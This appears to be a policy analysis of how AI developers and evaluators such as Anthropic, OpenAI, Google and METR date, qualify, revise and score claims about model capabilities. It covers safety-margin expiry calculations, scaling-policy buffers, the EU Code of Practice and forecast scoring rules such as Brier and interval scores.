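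The wording of Anthropic's conclusions is less clear than the dating. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argued that its main claims implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Readers can't tell from the new rating alone whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure about them. Separate statements of the level of risk and of Anthropic's confidence in it would have made this clear.

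Both of Anthropic's 2026 reports have sections headed "Looking forward". In the February report, these mainly describe Anthropic's plans, such as developing new tests as the old ones saturate, and don't forecast what its models will be able to do. Mowshowitz notes that the misalignment part of the August report covers only risks from present models, and he would have liked projections as well.

### OpenAI's measurements and its target

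OpenAI has published figures with clear dates. On 18 November 2026, it released OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which is about how much its coding agents contribute to its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
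|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differed by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures are estimates of past performance. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and that the company left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The human times are also estimates. The mix of tasks was changing too, because researchers had begun to give agents longer and higher-level work. If the tasks within each band became harder between March and October, the figures understate the improvement.

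In one paragraph of the September publication, OpenAI also wrote that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

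The claim about the intern concerns an existing system, but the definition has no success rate, so it is compatible with agents completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October. The definition also allows human help, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length in the six months before September. A reader who took "reached the goal" to mean that agents could work alone for days would have been badly mistaken.

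OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target. A company can set a target that it thinks it has a 30% chance of meeting, or one that it is almost sure to meet. Readers therefore can't infer OpenAI's forecast from the date unless OpenAI also gives a probability.

### A label for each kind of claim

Suppose a developer writes: "Our tests show that AI cannot yet carry out a network attack on its own, and we do not expect this to change soon." The sentence is invented, but it mixes all four kinds of claim. Written separately, they might be:

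- **Observed performance:** "Between 3 and 14 August 2026, Model K failed all 12 of our simulated network attacks."
- **Elicitable capability:** "There is a 10% chance that a skilled team with $50,000 and three months could get Model K to complete at least one of them."
- **Nowcast:** "There is a 25% chance that on 31 August some developer had a model that such a team could get to complete one."
- **Forecast:** "There is a 40% chance that some developer will have such a model by 28 February 2027."

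Across the last three claims, the probability can't fall from one line to the next, because each claim implies the one after it. A developer that wrote 25% for the present and 15% for February would find a mistake in its reasoning that the original sentence would have hidden.

The numbers also give information that "we do not expect this to change soon" left out. That phrase fits a 40% chance, since the event would still probably not happen, but a security agency would prepare very differently for 40% than for 2%. ICD 203 calls both 25% and 40% "unlikely", so its verbal terms alone would hide the difference between the nowcast and the forecast.

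A full label gives the details behind each sentence.

| Field | Observed performance | Elicitable capability | Nowcast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Model K, version 2 | Model K, version 2 | Best model at any developer, released or not | Best model at any developer, released or not |
| Date | Tests of 3–14 August 2026 | Methods published by 14 August | State on 31 August, evidence to 20 August | State on 28 February 2027, forecast made on 31 August |
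| Conditions | 12 tasks, 10 attempts each, simple scaffold, 20 million tokens per attempt | Skilled team, $50,000, three months, fine-tuning allowed | Same effort | Same effort, breaks in the trend included |
| Evidence | Test logs | The tests and two weeks of failed fine-tuning | Public scores and private results from two developers | Past growth and developers' known plans |
| Probability | Up to 22% success on similar tasks (95% limit) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
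| Expiry | None for the record; retest if the model changes | 14 November, or sooner if a better method appears | 30 September, or the next major release | 28 February 2027 |

The 22% is calculated the same way as for any run of failures. The calculation treats the 12 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks and counts repeated attempts at each task as a single result. Anyone can check the forecast on its expiry date.

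To make a projection instead, the developer should state the assumption in the sentence, as in "If progress continues at the 2026 rate, some model will complete one by February." The conditions field would then contain that rate, and the probability field would cover only the uncertainty that remains if the assumption holds.

The label is an original proposal that combines existing practices. The separation of evidence from judgement comes from ICD 203, the treatment of assumptions from both ICD 203 and the IPCC, and the dates from METR and Anthropic. The fixed expiry date and the separate column for elicitable capability are new, although Anthropic's rules for extra analyses have a similar purpose to the expiry date. The column has no counterpart in other disciplines because better testing can't raise a quantity such as last quarter's GDP. Statements about confidence should go in the evidence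 field, away from the probability. Nobody has tested whether readers understand claims better with this label.

### Labels that disappear in the headlines

A careful label is of little use if journalists drop it, as quickly happened with OpenAI's November figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) kept the company's name and the two-to-four-hour range in its headline but dropped the month and the word "estimated". Udinmwen's TechRadar article, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), has the page title "AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help", which drops OpenAI's name as well. "Multi-hour" is also too broad, since the rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. AP's report on METR's assessment of Anthropic similarly omitted the assessment's restriction to well-specified tasks.

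The accurate version is only one word longer than the 12-word wording in TechRadar's title: "OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October." A developer can make it easier to copy by using it in its own headline and first sentence. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, a table one click away hardly helped readers, which suggests that a label in an appendix will do little. The object, the date and the probability therefore belong in the sentence itself, and the other fields can go in a table below. Some journalists will still write "now" instead of "in October", but anyone who wants a correction can then cite the original sentence.

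The other objection is that so many qualifications hide the message. The four claims are more than three times as long as the sentence they replace, and a busy minister may read none of them. Bernanke's criticism of fan charts supports this objection, because a precise picture of uncertainty is useless to people who can't tell what it means for them.

ODNI deals with the problem by requiring a clear main message at the start, and it tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". The invented developer could open with two sentences: "Model K failed all our network-attack tests in August. There is a 40% chance that some developer will have a model that can pass one by the end of February." This is only slightly longer than the original and adds what a minister most needs to know.

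Vague qualifications such as "may", "plausibly" and "in the near future" hide a message because they don't tell the reader how likely an event is or when to expect it. A probability and a date take up no more room, but they let others show that the writer was wrong, so a company with lawyers and shareholders may prefer the vague words.

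## How much margin to leave, and for how long

A finding that a developer's models are below a dangerous level needs an expiry date, because the developer keeps improving them after the test. The date depends on the safety margin, which is the gap between measured capability and the level considered dangerous. Even a margin that looks large, such as a measured time horizon of three hours when the dangerous level is 40 hours, has to cover measurement error, and further progress shrinks what is left.

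### What the margin has to cover

**Sampling error** arises because another set of tasks or runs would, by chance, have given a different score. Suppose a model's measured horizon is 3 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6 hours. Adding tasks would narrow that interval slowly. Four times as many unrelated tasks would halve its width on a logarithmic scale, lowering the upper end from 6 hours to about 4.2.

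**The elicitation gap** lowers scores but never raises them, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it. A thousand runs with a poor scaffold only give a precise estimate of how the model performs with that scaffold. The developer has to improve the elicitation or add an allowance for the capability it missed. Better elicitation has more than doubled scores on some tests, but doubling a score isn't the same as doubling a time horizon, so the developer can't take the allowance directly from those results.

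**Growth before the next test** is separate from measurement error, because even a perfect measurement becomes outdated when the developer trains a better model. The only ways to reduce this part of the margin are to test more often or develop models more slowly.

### Calculating the expiry date

Let *M* be the upper end of the measured horizon and *e* the elicitation factor, so that *M* × *e* is a cautious estimate of what the tested model could do. Let *lag* be the head start of the developer's unreleased models, in months, and *d* the doubling time. Then, *t* months after the test, the developer's best model has a horizon of

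*M* × *e* × 2^((*t* + *lag*)/*d*)

The finding expires when this reaches the dangerous level, *T*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *d* × log₂(*T* / (*M* × *e*)) − *lag*

Suppose *M* is 6 hours, *e* is 1.5, *T* is 40 hours and the lag is two months. The cautious estimate is 9 hours, which is 2.15 doublings below 40. If horizons double every four months, reaching 40 hours takes 8.6 months, so the finding holds for 6.6 months after subtracting the lag. If they double every seven months, it holds for about 13. This invented example shows how much of the apparent margin each allowance uses up.

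| Months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from 3 hours to 40 hours | 14.9 | 26.2 |
| Allowance for sampling error (3 hours becomes 6) | −4.0 | −7.0 |
| Allowance for elicitation (× 1.5) | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| Head start of unreleased models | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| **Time for which the finding holds** | **6.6** | **13.1** |

Someone who used only the central estimate of 3 hours would expect the finding to last more than twice as long as it does.

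The time remaining, *t*, is counted from the date of the test. If the developer publishes the result two months later, only 4.6 months remain at the faster pace. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to start within about three weeks of the test. *t* can also be negative. With a dangerous level of 12 hours and a doubling time of four months, it is −0.3, which means an unreleased model may have reached the dangerous level before the test.

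The formula covers all of a developer's models, including those it hasn't trained yet. A claim about one model lasts longer, because its weights stay the same and only elicitation methods improve. If better methods doubled the model's capability every 18 months, the claim would hold for about 39 months from the same starting numbers, with no lag to subtract. "This model is below the threshold" and "our models are below the threshold" therefore need different expiry dates, even when they are based on the same test.

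### Why multiplying worst cases goes too far

The worked example uses an upper limit for the measured horizon but a single guess for every other quantity. A more cautious developer might multiply the upper limits of all the quantities, but the result would be too high for the confidence level the developer attaches to it.

Suppose the next test is six months away. With the two-month head start, the developer has to allow for eight months of growth. It thinks horizons will most likely double every seven months, with a 2.5% chance that the doubling time is shorter than four months. Over eight months, horizons would grow by a factor of 2.2 with a seven-month doubling time and 4 with a four-month one. The elicitation factor stays at 1.5.

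Likely horizon at the next test = 3 × 1.5 × 2.2 ≈ 10 hours

Upper limits multiplied = 6 × 1.5 × 4 = 36 hours

There is a 2.5% chance that the true starting horizon is above 6 hours, and a 2.5% chance that growth is faster than a factor of 4. The two are unlikely to happen together. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the horizon has only about a 0.3% chance of exceeding 36 hours, and a 2.5% chance of exceeding about 25 hours. If the dangerous level were 30 hours, a developer would conclude that it needed safeguards before the next test if it multiplied the two limits, but not if it calculated the joint limit.

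A joint simulation finds this limit directly. The analyst draws a starting horizon and a growth rate at random, works out the horizon at the next test, and repeats this thousands of times. The limit is the value that 97.5% of the results fall below.

Simulation can also handle correlated errors, as METR's projection for OpenAI's models did. A test that overestimates the newest model's horizon also makes recent growth look too fast, so the two errors tend to occur together. The right limit is then between 25 and 36 hours, and it would reach 36 only if the errors were perfectly correlated.

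Multiplying worst cases is still a useful first check. If even 36 hours would be safe, nobody needs to run a simulation. But neither method protects against a source of error that the analyst left out, such as a breakthrough that changes the trend.

### Margins in Anthropic's and Google's policies

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, expressed its margin in "effective compute". This is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods, so better algorithms count as extra computing power. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* used the same idea in May 2024. Both companies have since dropped fixed numbers. The later rules in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and Anthropic's current policy.

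| Policy | Allowance for elicitation | Allowance for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Improvements costing under 1% of the training cost | Buffer of 6 times; tests at every 4-fold increase and every three months |
| Google, May 2024 | Any "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding | Buffer of 6 times or three months of fine-tuning; tests at the same intervals |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Resources that a realistic attacker would have | Tests at every 4-fold increase or after six months of better elicitation; informal forecasts |
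| Google, April 2026 | Scaffolding and computing time suited to each threat | Alert thresholds, which Google may adjust if progress speeds up |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Risk reports every three to six months; extra analyses for much more capable models |

In 2023, Anthropic deliberately made the buffer larger than the testing interval. If a model only just fails to trigger the warning in one test, its effective compute may have grown by a factor of four by the next. Since the warning was meant to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. Google made its buffer the same size as its interval, so in the same situation a model would reach the dangerous level just as the next test was due. It could pass that level if its effective compute grew almost sixfold and it also gained almost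 three months of fine-tuning in the same interval.

Anthropic also built an allowance into the scoring of its 2023 autonomy tests. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half of the tasks triggered the warning. The rule is cautious, but a model with a true success rate of 10% still has about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten attempts at a task.

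**Why Anthropic dropped the numbers.** When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late.

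In October 2024, Anthropic removed the buffer and the 1% rule. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), evaluation science was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer needed, and new research could make specific methods outdated. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

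In place of the buffer, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round. Its testers also had to allow for someone stealing or fine-tuning the model in the following months, although Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate. If a model came out just below the threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual factor of four until the safeguards were ready. This was sensible because it matched the amount of further training allowed to the remaining margin.

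The February 2026 rewrite replaced the testing schedule with regular risk reports. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's reasons was that reaching a threshold under the old policy would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A wide margin makes this incentive stronger, because the company would have to take those measures or pause while the danger is still some way off.

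Google's current rule for alert thresholds keeps the purpose of a buffer but doesn't fix its size. An alert threshold should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again for later versions that differ enough to undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the alert thresholds. It may also reset a threshold if a model triggers the alert but turns out to be far from the critical level.

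Google treats the elicitation gap differently for AI research. For most risks, it accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than Google itself, so it may use its own progress at speeding up research as evidence. That is a good argument for a small elicitation factor in this area, provided that the safety assessors are told what the research teams have achieved.

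The old fixed buffers had a weakness, since nobody could check whether a test was triggered at a sixth of the dangerous level. But a buffer in effective compute adapts better than a calendar rule when the pace of progress changes. In the example Anthropic uses to define a doubling of progress, effective compute normally grows nine-fold a year, so a four-fold increase takes 7.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, the same increase takes 3.8 months, and a rule that requires a test at every four-fold increase automatically brings the test forward.

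A six-month schedule does not adjust this way. Effective compute triples in six months at the normal pace, but at double the pace it grows ninefold, which is more than Anthropic's entire old buffer. Anthropic's rules on extra analyses close some of this gap, but only if the company judges a new model to be significantly more capable or more dangerous. If progress does double, Anthropic would have good reason to bring back an interval based on capability, even if it can't justify an exact buffer.

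### What the European Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

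Under the chapter, a developer divides each risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would need. Where it has defined tiers, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

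This is close to asking for *t*. The developer can also answer better than outsiders, because it knows how capable its unreleased models are and doesn't have to guess the lag. A developer could still meet the wording with a range too wide to be informative, such as 2027 to 2035.

**Elicitation.** The Commission expects developers to account for the software others may build around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Assessing the bare model with a small token budget would therefore fall short of the chapter's principles. When identifying risks, developers should also consider where research and development is heading, not only what their existing models have done.

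**Updates.** A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and repeat it if certain conditions arise later. It can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or changes in the tools, users or computing time available to the model. For example, a developer could test at every four-fold increase in compute, every three months, or whenever it gives the model a new tool, whichever comes first.

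The developer also has to keep its framework up to date, including the estimated dates, and record how and why each version changed. In principle, this gives the EU's AI Office a series of dated forecasts from each company. The public may not see them, because EU confidentiality rules protect what developers send to the office. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting doubted that the office had the capacity to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a technical foresight unit because this work was "nobody's job". Without one, the estimates could go unexamined.

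### When nobody knows the dangerous level

All these calculations need a value for *T*, the horizon at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows that value, and nobody can find it by testing models until one causes a catastrophe. It is therefore fair to object that a result such as "6.6 months" is far too precise for such a poorly known input.

Uncertainty about *T* has a limited effect on the expiry date because the formula depends on the logarithm of *T*. Halving or doubling *T* moves the date by one doubling time. In the worked example with a four-month doubling time, the finding expires after 2.6 months if the dangerous level is 20 hours and after 10.6 months if it is 80 hours. Two people who disagree about *T* by this factor of four would still agree that the finding shouldn't stand for a year.

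Engineers handle a similar problem with safety factors. An aircraft designer usually makes the structure strong enough for 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, since materials vary and calculations contain errors. The less engineers know about a structure, the larger the factor they need. By the same reasoning, uncertainty about *T* is a reason for a larger margin rather than none.

The comparison supports leaving a margin, but it doesn't show how large it should be. Engineers can load sample parts until they break, and they have long records of past failures. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. The load on an aircraft also doesn't double every few months. A safety factor of two may protect a structure for decades, but at a four-month doubling time it gives an AI developer four more months.

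A developer doesn't need to know the exact level at which a capability becomes dangerous if it can defend a lower level as safe. METR took this approach when it argued that a 20-hour horizon was too short for either of the dangers it was studying. Someone who thinks the danger starts at 40 or 80 hours can still accept that argument. A finding based on the lower number expires sooner, but people can dispute it using evidence that already exists, such as how agents with shorter horizons fail at real work.

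Another approach is to define the level by risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests setting one threshold at a maximum yearly risk and the threshold below it at a hundredth of that. If the higher threshold were a risk of 0.01% a year before safeguards, the lower would be 0.0001%. This makes clear how much danger the company is willing to accept, but someone still has to work out which capabilities produce that risk. A hundredfold difference in risk could correspond to a large or small difference in capability.

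The dangerous level, *T*, can also change. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model might need weaker safeguards later if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. Such progress would raise *T* and keep the finding valid for longer. Worse defences, or a new way for attackers to combine many models, would lower *T*. An expiry date should therefore stop applying if *T* changes, even if no new model has come out.

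For some dangers, there is no scale on which to measure *T*. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can replace rare weapons specialists, and nobody has a doubling time for that. In such cases, a developer can leave a margin by watching for an easier ability that should come first. In 2025, Anthropic used an early checkpoint for automated research, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones, though it also intends these to capture significant risks of their own. Anthropic writes in its current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research.

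A checkpoint is useful only if models reach it early enough for the developer to respond before they gain the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought this was one of the assumptions that nobody could justify in 2024. Where a scale exists, a developer can at least publish the values it used for *M*, *e*, *d*, *T* and the lag. A reader who thinks 40 hours is too high can then put in 20 and see that the finding expires four months earlier.

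## How claims should be revised and scored

An expiry date depends on measurements, such as a model's time horizon, and on projections, such as how fast horizons will grow. Evaluators should revise a measurement whenever they improve the test or find a mistake in the data, even if the model they tested hasn't changed. Nobody should alter a projection before its date arrives, because its author and readers will need the original wording to score it. A forecaster who learns something in the meantime can publish a new projection beside the old one.

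### Data vintages in economics

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) publishes its "advance" estimate of GDP growth about 30 days after a quarter ends. It publishes a second estimate at 60 days and a third at 90, and makes larger revisions every year and roughly every five years. Some of the best data, such as tax records, take months or years to arrive, and an estimate delayed until all of them were in would be of little use.

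Between 2000 and 2024, the estimate of real GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third versions. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, found a larger average change of 1.21 points between the advance and latest estimates for 1999–2022, so it would not be unusual for a first figure of 2.0% to end up as 0.8% or 3.2%. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not have improved the early figures. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) reports that the early estimates show the correct direction of change 95% of the time.

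Fixler and colleagues say these figures measure reliability, meaning how closely repeated estimates of the same quarter's GDP agree. The figures can't measure accuracy, because nobody observes the true value of GDP. Nobody observes the true value of a model's time horizon either.

Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, use "vintage" for the data available on a particular date. They collected the US economic data available in the middle of each quarter from November 1965 onwards. The work took years, partly because old publications often printed revised figures without the date of the revision. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* still offers the complete history of each series.

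Old vintages show what people knew when they made a decision or a forecast. According to the 1995 vintage, US business investment grew 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s. In the 1999 vintage the figure was 2.7%, largely because the government had changed its method of adjusting for prices. An economist who tests a forecasting method on the 1999 data gives it information that nobody had in 1995.

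The choice of vintage also affects how accurate a forecast looks. Croushore and Stark used a simple model to forecast output growth over the following year, starting in 1965 and repeating the exercise every quarter. They then compared the same forecasts with three sets of figures. The typical error was 2.38 points against the 1999 vintage, 2.67 against the figures available a year after each forecast period, and 2.80 against the last figures before the next major overhaul.

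### How METR changed the scores of models it had already tested

On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 others, mostly because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or were scored wrongly. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them.

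METR then retested 14 of its 33 models. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the new series a few days later, on 3 February. The new figure for that model comes from Wikipedia's article *METR*, which collects the organisation's scores. The other figures below come from METR's announcement.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
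| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 57 min | +37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. Most of the new estimates are inside the old 95% intervals, but GPT-4's is just below the old lower bound of 4.0 minutes. The new tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

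Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. The revision is more like a government changing how it defines investment than one receiving late tax records.

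On 3 March, METR made a second revision to correct a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty in the calculation had made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 4 hours 53 minutes, almost back to its original value. For a time, Wikipedia listed both figures for Opus 4.6, the old one in the text and the new one in the table. The table also compared the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 with the uncorrected figure for Opus 4.5, which made the improvement between them look smaller than it was.

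More revisions of this size are possible. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The model's rare failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Using only METR's private tasks would lower the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the alternatives METR tried reduced the horizons of recent models, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. So readers don't know whether to expect revisions to raise METR's figures, lower them or average out at zero, as GDP revisions do.

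### Judging an old projection with new data

METR used the old tasks to project an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI in April 2026. By then, it was scoring models on the new tasks.

A revision can easily reverse a verdict. Claude Opus 4.6's first published score, in February, was above METR's limit for OpenAI. Its corrected score was below that limit, although nobody had tested the model again. Anyone who had wrongly applied the limit to the whole industry would have had to change their mind about the model within 11 days.

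OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at about 5.7 hours, was below the limit on either version of the data. Whether progress was faster or slower than the trend is less clear, because the two versions give different projections. The old figures were 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as METR first reported it, and a doubling time of 165 days. Extending them by 142 days gives 4.9 hours for 10 April, so GPT-5.4 looks ahead of the trend. The Time Horizon 1.1 figures, 3 hours 57 minutes and 131 days, give 8.4 hours, so GPT-5.4 looks behind. It still looks behind if the starting point is reduced by 20%, the most that the March correction took off any recent model, because the projection is then 6.7 hours.

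Comparing GPT-5.4's result with the new figures is fairer to the model, because both come from similar tasks. But it doesn't test what METR projected in November 2025 from the data it had then. Testing that would require running GPT-5.4 on the old tasks. Evaluators should therefore keep old tests in working order and say in advance which version will be used to score a projection. Croushore and Stark mention the argument that forecasts should be judged against data from soon afterward, because forecasters shouldn't have to predict changes in method.

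### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. To compare forecasters, one averages their scores over many questions.

The hypothetical developer of Model K gave a 40% chance that some developer would have a model able to pass a network-attack test by 28 February 2027. Suppose a rival gives the same outcome a 10% chance.

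| | Forecast of 40% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Some developer has such a model | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| No developer has one | 0.16 | 0.01 |

If the true chance is 40%, the first forecaster can expect a score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, while the rival can expect a worse score of 0.33. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". A company that announces 10% to sound reassuring will score worse over many forecasts. On a single question, though, the rival has a 60% chance of getting the better score even if the first forecaster is right.

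Evaluators can also use proper scoring rules to choose between ways of analysing a test. Choosing a method by its score on unseen tasks is safer than choosing it after seeing which answer it gives. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, predicted a model's success on it from the other tasks, and scored the predictions. The most accurate method gave all models the same slope instead of estimating one for each. METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 under that method, instead of 12. Fithian used proper scoring rules similarly and found that his revised horizons predicted results better than the usual ones.

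### Scoring a range

For a range, the interval score adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range. If a forecaster thinks the result will be between *l* and *u* with probability 1 − α, then

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

Lower is better again. A very wide range rarely misses but always scores badly for its width.

Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 gave a 20% chance of a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40 hours. That leaves a 60% probability for the range from 15 to 40 hours, so α is 0.4 and the penalty factor is 5. Since horizons grow by doubling, it makes sense to measure distances in doublings. This range spans log₂(40/15) = 1.42 doublings. The last column shows an invented forecaster who gave the same probability to a range of 10 to 100 hours.

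| Result | Cotra's range | Range of 10–100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 1.42 | 3.32 |
| 60 hours | 1.42 + 5 × 0.58 = 4.34 | 3.32 |
| 100 hours | 1.42 + 5 × 1.32 = 8.02 | 3.32 |

Nobody can score the forecast until the year ends. If the result is 40 hours, roughly the working week that Faisal reported in November, Cotra's forecast would narrowly avoid a penalty. But METR has changed its tasks twice since the forecast, and the score may depend on which version is used. Cotra's later guess of "over 100 hours" can't have an interval score because it has no upper bound and no probability.

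### When the condition fails

If a major breakthrough had occurred before April, METR's projection would have been void, neither right nor wrong, because the results would not have shown how capable models would have been without the breakthrough.

This rule is easy to abuse. Suppose an analyst publishes 20 upper limits, each of which should hold 95% of the time, and models exceed four of them. The analyst then says the trend broke in three of those four cases and drops them from the record. That leaves 16 successes out of 17, or 94%, which is close to the stated 95%. Only 80% of the original 20 limits held.

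METR's plan to define a projection's conditions by inputs, such as growth in computing power, would make it harder to blame a missed projection on a failed condition. The analyst can also give a probability that the condition will fail. That probability gets a Brier score whether or not the condition fails, so an analyst who repeatedly calls failure unlikely and then blames it for missed projections will build up a poor record.

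If the analyst publishes the whole calculation, others can still learn from a void projection by substituting the actual growth in compute and checking whether the rest of the method would have given the right answer.

### How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Five weeks after Cotra's January 14 forecast, METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was half an hour below the bottom of Cotra's range for the end of December. Cotra had also put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had thought this a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 Cotra considered it about right. If full automation doesn't happen by then, the 10% forecast will score 0.01 and a 1% forecast would score 0.0001, a difference too small to be much help in judging either forecaster.

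Other forecasts were wrong in different directions. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and xAI's Grok 4 all reached the task lengths predicted for them one to three months early. Yet in November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded from the same score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that progress was somewhat slower than the extremely rapid progress the scenario described. His own estimate had moved to "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, according to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. The February 2025 prediction by Pimpale and colleagues for a software benchmark was about six points too high.

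These cases don't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate AI. There are also few of them, and most rely on METR's tasks, so an error in those tasks would affect several at once. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which equals about two and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months. That is as large as most of the errors CivAI found. A fair test would require recalculating the predicted curve on the new tasks too.

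A better record would come from many people answering the same questions on the same day, with probabilities, fixed dates and a named version of each test.

### What should trigger an early update

Some news is too important to wait for the next scheduled report. What needs to change depends on the news.

| News | Revise | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A new elicitation method works much better | Claims about elicitable capability, and safety margins based on them | The recorded score, with its original setup |
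| A model does surprisingly well | Nowcasts; publish a new projection | The old projection, for scoring |
| Someone finds an error in a test | The score and every claim that depends on it | The old score, marked as an earlier vintage |

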